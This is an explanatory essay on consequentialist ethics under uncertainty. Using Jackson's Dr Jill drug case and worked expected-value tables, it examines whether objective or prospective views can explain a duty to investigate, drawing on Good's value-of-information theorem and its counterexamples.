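# The duty to investigate before acting: objective and prospective consequentialism

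## Dr Jill's three drugs and two standards of right action

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. Consequentialists disagree about whether the results that matter are those an act would actually have or those the agent has reason to expect. This disagreement matters more when people don't know what their choices will lead to. It bears in particular on the duty to investigate, the apparent obligation to find out more before making a risky choice. A doctor who doesn't know what a drug will do to her patient should surely run a test if one is available, but it is less obvious that every consequentialist can explain why.

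The philosopher Frank Jackson introduced Dr Jill, the doctor at the centre of the debate, in "Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection" (*Ethics*, 1991). Her patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and she can prescribe one of three drugs. She has concluded from the medical literature that drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

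Elinor Mason (2013) observes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* that nearly everyone who has written about the case thinks Jill should prescribe A. To make the case easier to discuss, Mason stipulates that, unknown to Jill, B would cure John completely and C would kill him.

Jackson made the case famous, but Mason credits its structure to Donald Regan, as does Holly Smith in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011). Regan gives a version in an endnote to *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). His two characters, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, or neither does, the result is worth 10 units; if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. Whiff can also override the arrangement, which yields 9 units whatever Poof does. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, then pushing and not pushing are each worth 5 units on average, so Whiff should override,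 even though overriding cannot be the best act available. Drug A plays the same role in Jill's case, where a life is at stake.

### Three views of what Jill ought to do

On the **objective view**, or objectivism, an act is right if its actual results would be at least as good as those of any alternative, whatever the agent knows. G. E. Moore held it in 1912, and Fred Feldman has defended it since the 1980s. Because B is the cure, this view implies that Jill ought to prescribe it. Mason reports that Feldman discusses a case with the same structure as Jackson's and concludes that the right treatment is the one that would actually be best.

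On the **prospective view**, or prospectivism, an act is right if it is the best choice given the agent's evidence, which usually means the one with the highest expected value. Jackson holds a version of it, as does Michael Zimmerman, who named it. The view implies that Jill ought to prescribe A.

On the **subjective view**, or subjectivism, what an agent ought to do depends on what she actually believes, whether or not her evidence supports it. H. A. Prichard argued for this view in "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (1932). W. D. Ross had assumed the objective view in *The Right and the Good* (1930), but was persuaded by Prichard and rejected it in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). One of Ross's arguments was that an act cannot be right unless it is reasonable. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman illustrates this with a careless Jill who throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath,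 and happens to pull out the best one. He thinks the argument is poor, because even if it counts against the objective view, it gives no reason to think that Jill's duty depends on her beliefs rather than her evidence.

In Jackson's case Jill's beliefs match her evidence, so the prospective and subjective views agree on drug A. Zimmerman changes the story so that each of the three views picks a different drug: one drug would in fact be best for John, Jill believes another would be, and the available evidence points to the third. He rejects the subjective view because, among other things, it would let people discover their duties just by looking into their own minds, and it would count a person with monstrous convictions as acting rightly whenever he acted on them. Most of the recent dispute is therefore between objectivists and prospectivists.

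Writers use different labels for these views. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, uses "subjective consequentialism" for the view that permissibility depends on the agent's evidence, which is the prospective view. The boundary between the views is not perfectly sharp either. Mason points out that Jackson's own version starts from the beliefs Jill actually has, even if they are foolish, and combines them with an account of what she *ought* to value.

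### The arithmetic of the safe drug

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death, and assumes that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. It simplifies Jackson's case slightly by treating the partial cure from A as certain, whereas Jackson made it very likely.

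| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

The expected value of drug B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug C has the same expected value. Drug A has a value of 90 either way.

The particular numbers are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. If Jill thought that B had a probability *p* of being the cure, B's expected value would be 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which exceeds the safe drug's 90 only when *p* is above 0.95. Zimmerman uses different figures (50 for the cure, 40 for the partial cure, −100 for death), which give each of the two gambles an expected value of −25 and the safe drug 40.

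The definition of the prospective view includes "usually" because some prospectivists don't want to commit to this formula. Mason suggests that when a risk falls disproportionately on one person or group, it may be morally better to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule also favours drug A.

Because B is in fact the cure, an objectivist looks only at the column for that possibility, where B gets 100 and A gets 90. Jill doesn't know which column she is in, but she can see that A doesn't come top in either. She therefore knows for certain that A is not the objectively best act, while B and C each have an even chance of being so. If she did whatever was most likely to be objectively right, she would rule out the one drug she should prescribe and have to pick between a cure and a poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as the central point of Jackson's example. It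 is also an objection to Zimmerman's first, deliberately rough statement of the prospective view, which says that an agent ought to do what is *probably* the best option. He later replaces it with a formulation in terms of expectable value, his term for expected value when the agent may also be unsure what is valuable.

Jill's certainty makes her case worse for objectivists than ordinary ignorance would. A reviewer of Zimmerman's later work, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a simpler example for comparison. A doctor can give penicillin for an annoying but non-fatal condition, or do nothing. For all she knows, the penicillin could be a cure or a poison, and in fact it is a cure. The objective view implies that she must prescribe it, which sounds wrong. But if she accepts that view and withholds the drug, she can tell herself that she doesn't know what she ought to do. If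 Jill accepts the objective view and prescribes A, she does something she knows to be wrong. Zimmerman thinks this refutes the view because, as he understands moral obligation, a conscientious person never knowingly violates it.

The reviewer is less sure, and offers objectivists a reply. Conscientious people normally avoid what they know to be wrong because they can usually identify something permissible to do instead. When they can't, they may accept a small wrong to avoid risking a far greater one. On the figures in the table, prescribing A is certain to fall short of the best result by 10, while prescribing B or C has an even chance of falling short by 200. An objectivist can take that comparison seriously and still call A wrong. But the reviewer remarks on how odd it would be for Jill to think "I know this is wrong, but" while handing John a harmless drug.

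### Rightness and how to choose

Objectivists can also soften the verdict by distinguishing a **criterion of rightness**, which states what makes an act right, from a **decision procedure**, a method by which an agent chooses. The two may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the distinction to R. Eugene Bales (1971). In investing, the best share to have bought is the one that rose the most, but an investor would be foolish to try to buy only that share instead of spreading her money. An objectivist can likewise hold that B is the right drug, because it would have the best result, but that Jill should choose by comparing expected values, which will lead her to A.

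Prospectivists also need the distinction between criterion and procedure. Expected value can serve as both when there are as few options as Jill has, but in other cases it may take too long or be too difficult to work out. Even someone who accepts it as the criterion would then do better to follow a rule of thumb.

Jackson wanted an ethical theory itself to guide action, rather than leaving that to a separate procedure. He argued that the fact that an act would have the best results cannot guide a person who cannot know it, and that a proper ethical theory has to include "a story from the inside of an agent". Sahar Heydari Fard, in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, describes him as moving from a criterion external to the agent towards one that the agent can apply. Her example of an external criterion is Peter Railton's (1984), on which all that matters is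 whether the act in fact produced the most good.

Mason, who is herself a prospectivist, doubts that this is a good reason for the view. If rightness depends on what a reasonable person would believe in Jill's position, a less than reasonable Jill may be unable to work out what is right, and then the prospective standard guides her no better than the objective one. Feldman, who describes in *Actual Utility and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006) how cases like Jill's led some philosophers to adopt expected utility, makes a similar objection. Mason's own argument starts from the obvious answer to Jackson's case, that Jill should not run a substantial risk of killing John to treat a skin complaint. Mason takes this to show that whether an act is right depends partly on its risks, whereas the goodness of an outcome does not depend on what anyone knew.

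### One "ought" or several

Some philosophers think there is little to dispute here. On their view, Jill objectively ought to prescribe B and prospectively ought to prescribe A, and these statements no more conflict than "it is late" said in London conflicts with "it is early" said in New York. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses Andrew Sepielli's names for the two camps. "Dividers" accept several legitimate senses of "ought", while "debaters" think there is only one and that the views are competing accounts of it. Ordinary speech gives dividers some support, because people can call either choice right without sounding confused. In an example of Mason's, Jill later learns that B was the cure and says that the right thing would have been to prescribe it, while her patient says that she did the right thing in choosing the safe drug.

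Zimmerman imagines Jill asking a well-informed friend which drug she ought to give John, in the version of the story where each view picks a different one. The friend tells her what she ought to do objectively, subjectively and prospectively. Jill complains that he is evading the question, because she can give John only one drug and wants to know which "ought" she should act on. Zimmerman holds that the question a conscientious person asks has a single answer, and that the purpose of a theory of obligation is to supply it.

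Smith is a divider, and she argues that Zimmerman's reasoning would defeat his own view along with the objective one. Her doctor, Harry, has a patient with a tremor. He can do nothing, which at worst costs the patient the use of a foot, or he can choose between two treatments, which at worst cost her the use of her left or her right hand. Harry cannot estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing rather than risk the use of a hand. He would then knowingly do what is wrong on the prospective view, just as Jill knowingly does what is wrong on the objective view. Smith concludes that the argument from conscientiousness cannot establish any single standard, because even if we adopted a more cautious one, a doctor who knew still less than Harry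 could raise the same problem for it. The objection led Zimmerman to change his account of which evidence counts.

This removes the best argument for the one-sense view but does not refute it. Whether "ought" has one sense or more matters for the duty to investigate. A divider can say that Jill ought to find out more in one sense of "ought" but not in another, whereas a debater has to derive the duty from whichever view she thinks correct.

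### Adding a test

In Jackson's story Jill has no way to find out which drug is the cure. Suppose instead that a laboratory test can tell her, but John's skin will go on itching during the short delay. She can prescribe A, B or C today, or she can test first and then prescribe whichever of B and C turns out to cure him. Most people would expect a good doctor to test. But B is in fact the cure, so prescribing it today as a guess would cure John sooner than testing first. Some philosophers have concluded from this that only the prospective view can require the test.

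## The argument that only the prospective view requires Jill to test first

Once Jill can run a test, the objection to the objective view changes. Jackson's case concerns a safe drug that is certain to fall short of the best result. The new case concerns an act whose whole point is to find out which drug is best. A person who judges acts by their actual results might seem well placed to recommend it, since she has every reason to want to know what those results will be. The argument that she can't recommend it goes like this:

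1. Jill ought to test before she prescribes.
2. On the objective view, Jill ought to test first only if no alternative open to her would have a better actual result.
3. Prescribing B at once is open to her.
4. Prescribing B at once would have a better actual result than testing first.
5. So, on the objective view, it is not true that Jill ought to test first (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So the objective view is false (from 1 and 5).

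Line 2 applies the definition of the objective view to the test, and lines 5 and 6 follow logically if "ought" means the same thing throughout. An objectivist who agrees that it does has to reject line 1, 3 or 4. The objective view also implies something harsher than line 5, that testing is wrong because Jill could do something better.

The prospective view does not appear in these lines. The conclusion that *only* the prospective view can require the test needs two more premises, that the prospective view does require it and that no rival view does.

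### A perfect test that costs 1

Suppose that the test identifies the cure without error, that the delay and the itching together lower the outcome's value by 1 on the scale of the earlier table, and that Jill would prescribe whichever drug the test identified.

| Option | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then prescribe the cure | 99 | 99 | 99 |
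| A now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B now | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C now | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Because B is the cure, prescribing it now scores 100 on the objective ranking, testing first scores 99, prescribing the safe drug A scores 90, and prescribing C scores −100. On the objective view, testing first is therefore wrong, because it scores 1 less than prescribing B. A prospectivist uses the scores in the last column, where testing first gets 99, A gets 90, and prescribing B or C without testing gets 0, and concludes that Jill ought to test first.

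If C were the cure, B and C would change places in the objective ranking and the test would stay second. Jill can work this out without knowing which drug cures, so she knows that testing is not the objectively best act, just as she knew this about drug A when she had no test. Both views rank testing above the safe drug. They disagree about giving B without testing, which for all Jill knows has an even chance of killing John. The objective ranking puts this 1 above testing, and the prospective ranking puts it 99 below.

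### How far the argument reaches

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let V be the actual value of the best act open to an agent, and let *c* be the value lost by investigating first. After investigating, she will do one of the acts that were open to her at the start, which will be worth at most V. Investigating and then acting is therefore worth at most V − *c*. If *c* is more than zero, that is less than V, so investigating is not the objectively best thing to do.

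This reasoning doesn't depend on the odds or the stakes. If John's death counts for −10,000 instead of −100, the expected value of guessing falls from 0 to −4,950, but testing is still objectively wrong by a margin of 1. Or suppose Jill has a thousand bottles, one holding the cure and the rest poison. On the objective view, she ought to pick the good bottle, and it would be wrong to spend a minute on a test that would find it. A less reliable test would be worth less on the prospective view, but the objective verdict would stay the same, because no test can achieve more than V − *c*.

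Reducing the test's drawbacks helps the objectivist only if none remain. A perfect test with no drawbacks, followed by B, would score 100, the same as B at once. Both acts would then be right, so Jill could either test or guess, provided she guessed B. Most people would think that a doctor who guessed when she could have found out the answer without any drawback had done something wrong, even if she guessed correctly. The objective view doesn't imply that she did.

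The argument assumes that testing first would have a worse result overall than prescribing the right drug at once. If Jill's test would also detect an unrelated illness, it might do John more good than the delay would do him harm. The objective view could then imply that she ought to run it, though not because she doesn't know which drug cures his skin. The argument also assumes that Jill can prescribe the right drug without testing. If the hospital pharmacy released B and C only to doctors with a test result, she could not prescribe B at once, and testing would have the best actual result of her remaining options.

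### Motorists, junctions and Dr Jill

The idea behind the argument predates the Dr Jill case. Prichard (1932), in *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*, imagined a motorist about to turn from a side road into a main road, who wonders whether he ought to slow down. Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics*, quotes Prichard's account of what the objective view implies. On that account, the motorist has a duty to slow down only if there is in fact traffic, so until he finds out, he can think only that he probably has such a duty. If the road turns out to be empty, he should conclude that he was mistaken and had no such duty. Prichard thought that this conflicted with how people ordinarily think about driving, and about every precaution that we regard as "of the nature of an insurance in the interest of some one else".

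Ross added his own examples. In one, a driver takes a corner fast, thinking that he may well meet a car, and there happens to be none. Ross says that nobody would call this right. In another, a man who has promised to return a friend's book posts it carelessly. The book may arrive anyway because the Post Office is vigilant, while a carefully posted one may go astray. When Ross still held the objective view, he accepted that the careless man does his duty if the book arrives. He tried to soften the paradox by calling the careful act morally better because it is more conscientious.

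Slowing down is partly a precaution and partly an investigation. It shortens the car's stopping distance, which helps even a driver who notices nothing, and it gives him more time to look. Drug A is purely a precaution, since it protects John from the risk of death but gives Jill no information. The test is purely an investigation, worth running only because its result will decide what she does next. Both raise the same difficulty for an objectivist, because each has a drawback that a lucky guess would avoid.

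But Jill's case is a bigger problem for the objectivist than the motorist's. If there is traffic, slowing down is objectively the best thing the motorist can do, so for all he knows it is his duty. Jill knows that, whichever drug is the cure, testing is not objectively best.

Ross also came close to stating a duty to investigate. He thought that a person with time to spare should go on considering until time runs out or further thought would no longer improve her judgement, because her act would then probably be nearer to the objectively right one. This supports Jill's test, which turns an even chance of choosing the cure into a certainty. Ross thought that people who must act without knowing should choose the act that seems most likely to produce the right result. Read literally, this rule gives the wrong answer when there is no test, because it rejects drug A, which has no chance of curing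 John completely.

Mason opens her paper on the two views with a modern case similar to Prichard's. She imagines driving home in the middle of the night towards a junction she knows well. Other cars are rare there, and she would probably see one coming, but at her speed a crash would probably kill somebody. If she gets home sooner, she can send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save a lot of people a lot of money. She stipulates that no car is coming. The email makes speeding through better than stopping, not merely harmless, so on the objective view she would be wrong to stop. Mason gives no figures, but suppose stopping would lose 1 unit of value and a crash would lose 10,000. Stopping then has the higher expected value whenever the chance that speeding through will cause a crash is greater than 1 in 10,000.

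The other ingredient, a choice in which the agent knows that the sensible act is not the best one, comes from Regan and Jackson. In the description Mason quotes, Jackson rules out a test by saying that "there is no way that she can tell" the cure from the killer. He needs this condition because if Jill could easily find out, drug A would no longer be the obvious choice. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, mainly argues that a consequentialist can justify special concern for friends and family, because people are better at predicting how their acts will affect those they know. Ignorance of results matters in that argument too. But the test is an addition to the story of Dr Jill, which by itself doesn't commit Jackson to any claim about a duty to investigate.

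### What a conscientious Jill would do

An objectivist can deny that Jill ought to test, and Mason points out that an example on its own is not an argument. Zimmerman gives an argument that relies on a premise about the conscientious person: "Conscientiousness precludes deliberately doing what one believes to be overall morally wrong". An act is overall wrong if it is wrong all things considered. He adds that a conscientious person need not believe that what she does is right, since she sometimes has to act before she has any belief about the matter.

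Zimmerman's argument about the safe drug also applies to the test. A conscientious Jill would test, although she knows that prescribing the right drug at once would be better by 1. If she accepted the objective view, she would be deliberately doing what she believed to be wrong, so by his premise the objective view must be mistaken.

This also removes an excuse that objectivists often rely on. Clayton Littlejohn, in a critical notice of *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a doctor who prescribes a drug because all her evidence indicates that it will cure her patient completely. The evidence is misleading, and the patient dies. An objectivist can say that the doctor acted wrongly but had a good excuse, because she was trying to do what was best. Jill doesn't have this excuse for testing, because she knows that testing isn't objectively best and chooses it anyway.

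Littlejohn nevertheless thinks the objectivist may have a way out. Perhaps a doctor who says "I ought to give the safe drug" means that she has a conditional duty to give it, given that she doesn't know which drug is best and that a guess could be disastrous. He compares her to an adviser who thinks a student would do best to go to law school but knows the student will only consider philosophy. The adviser can conscientiously recommend a good philosophy programme while still thinking law would be better. Similarly, Jill could have a duty to test given her ignorance, and an unconditional duty to prescribe B.

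The comparison is imperfect because the student knows the better choice and refuses it, whereas Jill can't identify hers. Littlejohn himself says that objectivists would owe an account of these conditional duties, and notes that Zimmerman doubts the distinction can help them. Peter Graham, an objectivist, answers more directly that people sometimes ought to do something they know is wrong in order to avoid risking something worse.

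Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may do something that *might* be wrong, and denies only that she would do what she believes to be wrong. Smith challenges this distinction by supposing that Jill also has evidence about ethics, which gives the objective view a 0.9998 chance of being true. Jill should still give the safe drug, although she runs a 0.9998 chance of acting wrongly. The same is true at 0.99998, and at any higher probability short of 1. Smith can find no reason why a conscientious person could accept any of these risks of acting wrongly but not the certainty of it. This is a serious objection, because the safe drug is the sensible choice at 0.9998 on account of the alternatives' much lower expected value, and their expected value is still much lower when the probability reaches 1.

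Littlejohn, like Smith with her case of Harry, uses the premise to argue against the prospective view. In his case a doctor has a safe drug worth 40 and two others, A and C, one worth 80 and the other −200. A professor will tell her truthfully which is which if she answers a probability question correctly, and otherwise will toss a coin to decide whether to tell the truth. Her answer is in fact correct, and he says that A is the drug worth 80. Littlejohn thinks that anyone as unsure of their arithmetic as he is of his should give the safe drug, even though A is prospectively best.

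This is less damaging than Harry's case. If the doctor's answer were wrong, the professor's word would be worthless, A and C would each have an expected value of −60, and the safe drug would be prospectively best. She suspects that she is passing over the choice that is best on her evidence, but unlike Harry, she doesn't know it.

Mason accepts the conclusion of the argument from conscientiousness but rejects the argument. She thinks it confuses two questions. The first is what a conscientious person would do. The most we can say is that they would assess the situation as carefully as they could and act on their own assessment, which a subjectivist can accept as readily as Zimmerman can. The second is what a conscientious person would ideally hope to do. In one sense they hope to do what is actually best, and in another they hope to do what is rational, so their hopes don't support either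 the objective or the prospective view.

### Whether only the prospective view can explain the duty

The argument doesn't show that only the prospective view can explain Jill's duty to test, since Prichard used his motorist example to defend the subjective view. If Jill believes what her evidence supports, she believes that testing is the best thing to do, so she ought to test on the subjective view too. To exclude that view, a prospectivist needs a case in which Jill is certain, for no good reason, that B is the cure. On the subjective view, she ought then to prescribe B at once, while on the prospective view she ought to test. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, therefore argues against both rival views before he defends expected value. He also concedes that there may be no very helpful answer to a person who asks what she ought to do when she doesn't know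 what she ought to do.

The strong claim is just as vulnerable to objectivists, because a single successful objectivist explanation would refute it. Objectivists already have a candidate in the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, since testing could be part of the best method of choosing even when it isn't the right act.

The weaker claim that the prospective view explains the duty better is easier to defend, because the same standard requires Jill to take drug A when she has no test and to test first when she has one. The objectivist must add a decision procedure, a conditional duty or a second sense of "ought".

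Mason's own case for the prospective view supports this weaker claim. She distinguishes consequentialism, on which the amount of good matters, from what she calls "bestness fetishism", on which only the largest possible amount counts. A tennis player who cares only about winning should risk a heavy defeat if that is her only chance of victory, because points short of a win are worth nothing to her. John's doctor is in a different position because a partial cure is worth a great deal.

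Mason then imagines a company that invests by computer program and cares only about profit. Its directors would want a program that balanced gains against risks, and it would be irrational for them to want one that always went for the best chance of the largest gain. They would presumably also want the program to buy market data whenever the data were likely to earn more than they cost, although a program that happened to guess right would make more money without them. An objectivist can agree with all of this as advice about programs, but has to resist Mason's further step, which is that rightness is itself an instruction to an agent, so the balancing belongs in the account of what is right.

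The objectivist also has to say which line of the numbered argument she rejects. Denying line 1, that Jill ought to test, contradicts a widely shared judgement. Few objectivists need to deny it, because they can accept line 1 in one sense of "ought" and apply the objective standard in another. Line 1 then doesn't conflict with the objective standard, and the dispute becomes whether the sense in which Jill ought to test is the one that matters.

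One could also deny line 3, that prescribing B at once is an option for Jill. She can pick up B and hand it to John, but she can't do so *knowing* that it is the cure. Zimmerman counts as an option anything over which the agent has a certain kind of personal control. Mason likewise says that both objectivists and prospectivists limit an agent's options to what she can physically do, and that anyone who wants a richer sense of "can" has to justify it. An objectivist who justified a richer sense would then have to accept that Jill's options, and so what she ought to do, depend on what she knows, which the objective view was supposed to deny.

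Line 4, that prescribing B at once has the better result, seems secure for a consequentialist who counts only John's health. But Zimmerman points out that the objective view is compatible with other theories of value. A virtue theorist might say that the right act is the one that actually displays the most compassion and care, whatever anyone believes about it. Testing would then be better than a lucky guess, and the objective view would require it. A rule-consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would do most good if people generally followed them, would find it harder to justify requiring the test. A rule that doctors should test before prescribing dangerous drugs would do a lot of good, but a rule that they should prescribe whatever will cure the patient would do more, if they all managed to follow it. The argument is therefore strongest against objectivists who rank single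 acts by their results.

Prospectivists accept all six lines, but they must defend a view that requires the test only on some figures. If the delay made John worse off by more than 10, testing first would be worth less than the 90 that Jill could get from drug A, and on the prospective view she ought to prescribe A without testing. That seems right if the skin complaint is minor and the wait is long enough. How much better the expected-value explanation is depends partly on whether it gives equally sensible answers when tests are slow, unreliable or repeated.

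## How much investigation the prospective view requires

On the prospective view, testing is one of Jill's options, and she compares it with the others by expected value. Unlike the value of prescribing a drug now, the value of testing depends on which drug she would choose afterwards. To calculate it, she finds the drug with the highest expected value for each possible test result, averages those expected values weighted by the probability of each result, and subtracts the cost of testing.

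In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces this method to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good arrived at it independently. In Pettigrew's example, his beliefs about the weather lead him to take an umbrella on a walk to the shops, and the day stays dry. The practical value of those beliefs is then the value of walking in dry weather with an umbrella. On this measure, evidence is worth gathering only for the choices it leads to.

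The **value of information** is the expected value of choosing after investigating, minus the expected value of the best choice available without it. It is simplest to leave out any value lost by investigating, then compare the two. For the perfect test, the value of information is 100 − 90 = 10, so Jill ought to prescribe drug A without testing if the value lost by testing is more than 10.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

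Suppose instead that the test points to the cure with probability *q* and to the poison otherwise, whichever of B and C is the cure. Jill first thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure, so after the test she should think that the drug it points to is the cure with probability *q*. Prescribing that drug then has an expected value of 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or 200*q* − 100, which is higher than drug A's 90 only if *q* is greater than 0.95.

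If *q* is lower than that, Jill should prescribe A whatever the test result. She therefore has no duty to run a test that is right 90% of the time. The result would raise her confidence in one of the drugs from 50% to 90%, but she would still prescribe A. If the test has any downside, the prospective view implies that she ought not to run it.

| Accuracy of the test | Value of prescribing the drug it points to | Best choice after the test | Value of information |
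|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | A | 0 |
| 95% | 90 | Either | 0 |
| 97% | 94 | The drug it points to | 4 |
| 99% | 98 | The drug it points to | 8 |
| 100% | 100 | The drug it points to | 10 |

Suppose a test is 99% accurate and using it lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Testing first then has an expected value of 97, compared with 90 for prescribing A immediately, so Jill ought to test. If the test is only 97% accurate and lowers the value by 5, the expected value of testing first falls to 89, and she ought to prescribe A without testing.

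The 90% test becomes useful if Jill can combine it with another. Suppose she has two tests, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When they agree, the drug they point to is the cure with probability 0.81 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.988, and prescribing it is worth about 97.6. In the other 18% of cases the results cancel out and Jill prescribes A. On average, running both tests is worth 0.82 × 97.6 + 0.18 × 90, or about 96.2. The pair has a value of information of 6.2, although neither test has any value alone, so Jill ought to run both if each costs 1. If they agree, a third such test would add only about 1.1, and she should skip it if it costs more than that.

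Raising the stakes can also remove a duty to test. If Jill follows a 97% test, she has a 3 in 100 chance of killing John, and all she gains is a complete cure of his skin complaint instead of a partial one. Most people would call that reckless. The problem lies in the invented figures, which make John's death only as bad as his cure is good. If his death counts for −10,000, prescribing the drug that the test points to is worth 10,100*q* − 10,000, which beats drug A only when *q*, the chance that the test is right, is more than about 99.9%. The 99% test, which had a value of 8, now has none, so Jill no longer has a duty to use it.

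This happens because drug A protects John however bad the poison is. A perfect test still has a value of 10, the difference between a complete and a partial cure. If drug A runs out and Jill has to prescribe B or C, a guess has an expected value of −4,950. The 90% test raises this to −910, so its value of information is 4,040. Higher stakes strengthen the duty to investigate when an agent can't avoid the risk. When she has a safe option, they mainly raise the standard of evidence she needs before giving it up.

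### Good's theorem

The value of information is never negative in these examples. Good proved in 1967 that this is true in general for agents who maximise expected value, provided that the evidence is free. The figures below illustrate this for the 99% test, before any cost, by giving the expected value that each drug would have after each result.

| Drug | If the test points to B | If the test points to C | Average |
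|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 98 | −98 | 0 |
| C | −98 | 98 | 0 |
| Best available | 98 | 98 | 98 |

A doctor who doesn't test has to pick one drug for both columns, and the best average she can get is 90. A doctor who tests can pick the best drug in each column, and the average of those is 98. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, present Good's reasoning with a table of this kind. The general proof takes five steps:

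1. The expected value of an act now is the average of the expected values it would have after each possible result of investigating, weighted by how likely the results are.
2. Call the act with the highest expected value now X.
3. After any given result, the agent will choose whichever act is best in the light of it. X is still available, so her choice will be worth at least as much as X given that result.
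4. Since this is true of every result, the average value of her choices is at least the average value of X.
5. By step 1, the average value of X is its expected value now. So choosing after investigating is worth at least as much as the best choice she could make without it.

In symbols, if P(*e*) is the probability of result *e* and V(*a*, *e*) is the expected value of act *a* given that result, then

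Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ V(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) V(*a*, *e*).

The left side is greater if at least one possible result would make X no longer the best act. If no result would, the two sides are equal, as in Jill's 90% test.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the inequality by comparing it to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. The second policy can't do worse, because it does at least as well as the single regime in every state.

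As Ahmed and Salow point out, evidence is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities, so Good isn't advising anyone to have every available accountant check their tax return. Evidence also isn't free if it spoils the thing it is about. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If she finds out who the villain is before she chooses, she will no longer enjoy the novel, so she may reasonably prefer not to know. But if the evidence is free and the proof's other assumptions are true, the prospective view never implies that an agent ought to avoid it.

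The theorem is about expected value, so it doesn't help the objectivist. A test that is 99% accurate will sometimes lead a doctor to choose the poison, and a patient who would have been safe with drug A will die because the doctor tested.

John bears all the risk in Jill's case, so a prospectivist might apply the rule that Mason suggested for such risks and compare only the worst outcomes. Unless the test is infallible, the worst outcome of testing and then prescribing the indicated drug is death, while the worst outcome of drug A is a partial cure. So under this rule, Jill could never be obliged to use even a test that errs once in a million times. Expected value gives a more plausible answer, because a small enough risk can be outweighed.

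### When free evidence can do harm

The proof also assumes that the agent has definite probabilities, that she knows what she has learned, and that her choosing to investigate has no bearing in itself on how her options will turn out. For each assumption, philosophers have found cases in which it fails and the agent does better, by her own standards, to stay ignorant.

**Imprecise probabilities.** Bradley and Steele discuss an agent whose evidence is too thin to support an exact probability. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Whatever the division, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

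Now suppose she can find out for free which urn the coin toss selected. She knows nothing about what that urn contains, so once she learns which it is, her probability for black will range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value from −1 to 3. If she is cautious and always chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, she will refuse the bet and get 0. She can foresee this, so she would pay any amount less than 1 not to be told.

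Bradley and Steele doubt that paying to avoid free evidence could be worth the money, since a sensible person would just ignore evidence that didn't help. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the agent's range. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits them to. So the harm comes from combining vague probabilities with a particular way of being cautious. It wouldn't affect Jill even if she knew nothing about how accurate her test was, because a cautious Jill would prescribe A with or without the test.

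**Evidence the agent may misread.** Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A person who looks at it can tell the hand's direction only to within one position. Before she looks, someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd-numbered position, and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even-numbered one. She thinks each is 50% likely to win, so she should buy neither.

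If she looks and the hand is at 53, her evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the number is even and buys the bet that loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so looking is certain to cost her 60 cents. She can't correct for this by betting the other way, because she would have to know exactly which three positions her evidence leaves open. If she knew that, she could work out that the hand is at the middle one, and her eyesight isn't good enough for her to know that.

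This example relies on a disputed account of perception, since some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. The loss also disappears if the glance leaves her most confident in the middle position. With 80% confidence in 53, she would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow reply to the first point that if Good's theorem depends on a far from obvious claim about perception, it can't be the platitude people take it for.

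Ordinary unreliability in a test doesn't cause the problem. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to agents who learn something without becoming certain of it, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to evidence that merely makes one hypothesis more likely relative to others. Jill's 90% test is often wrong, but she can read the result and knows how far to trust it. The problem would arise only if she might mistake one result for another and didn't allow for that.

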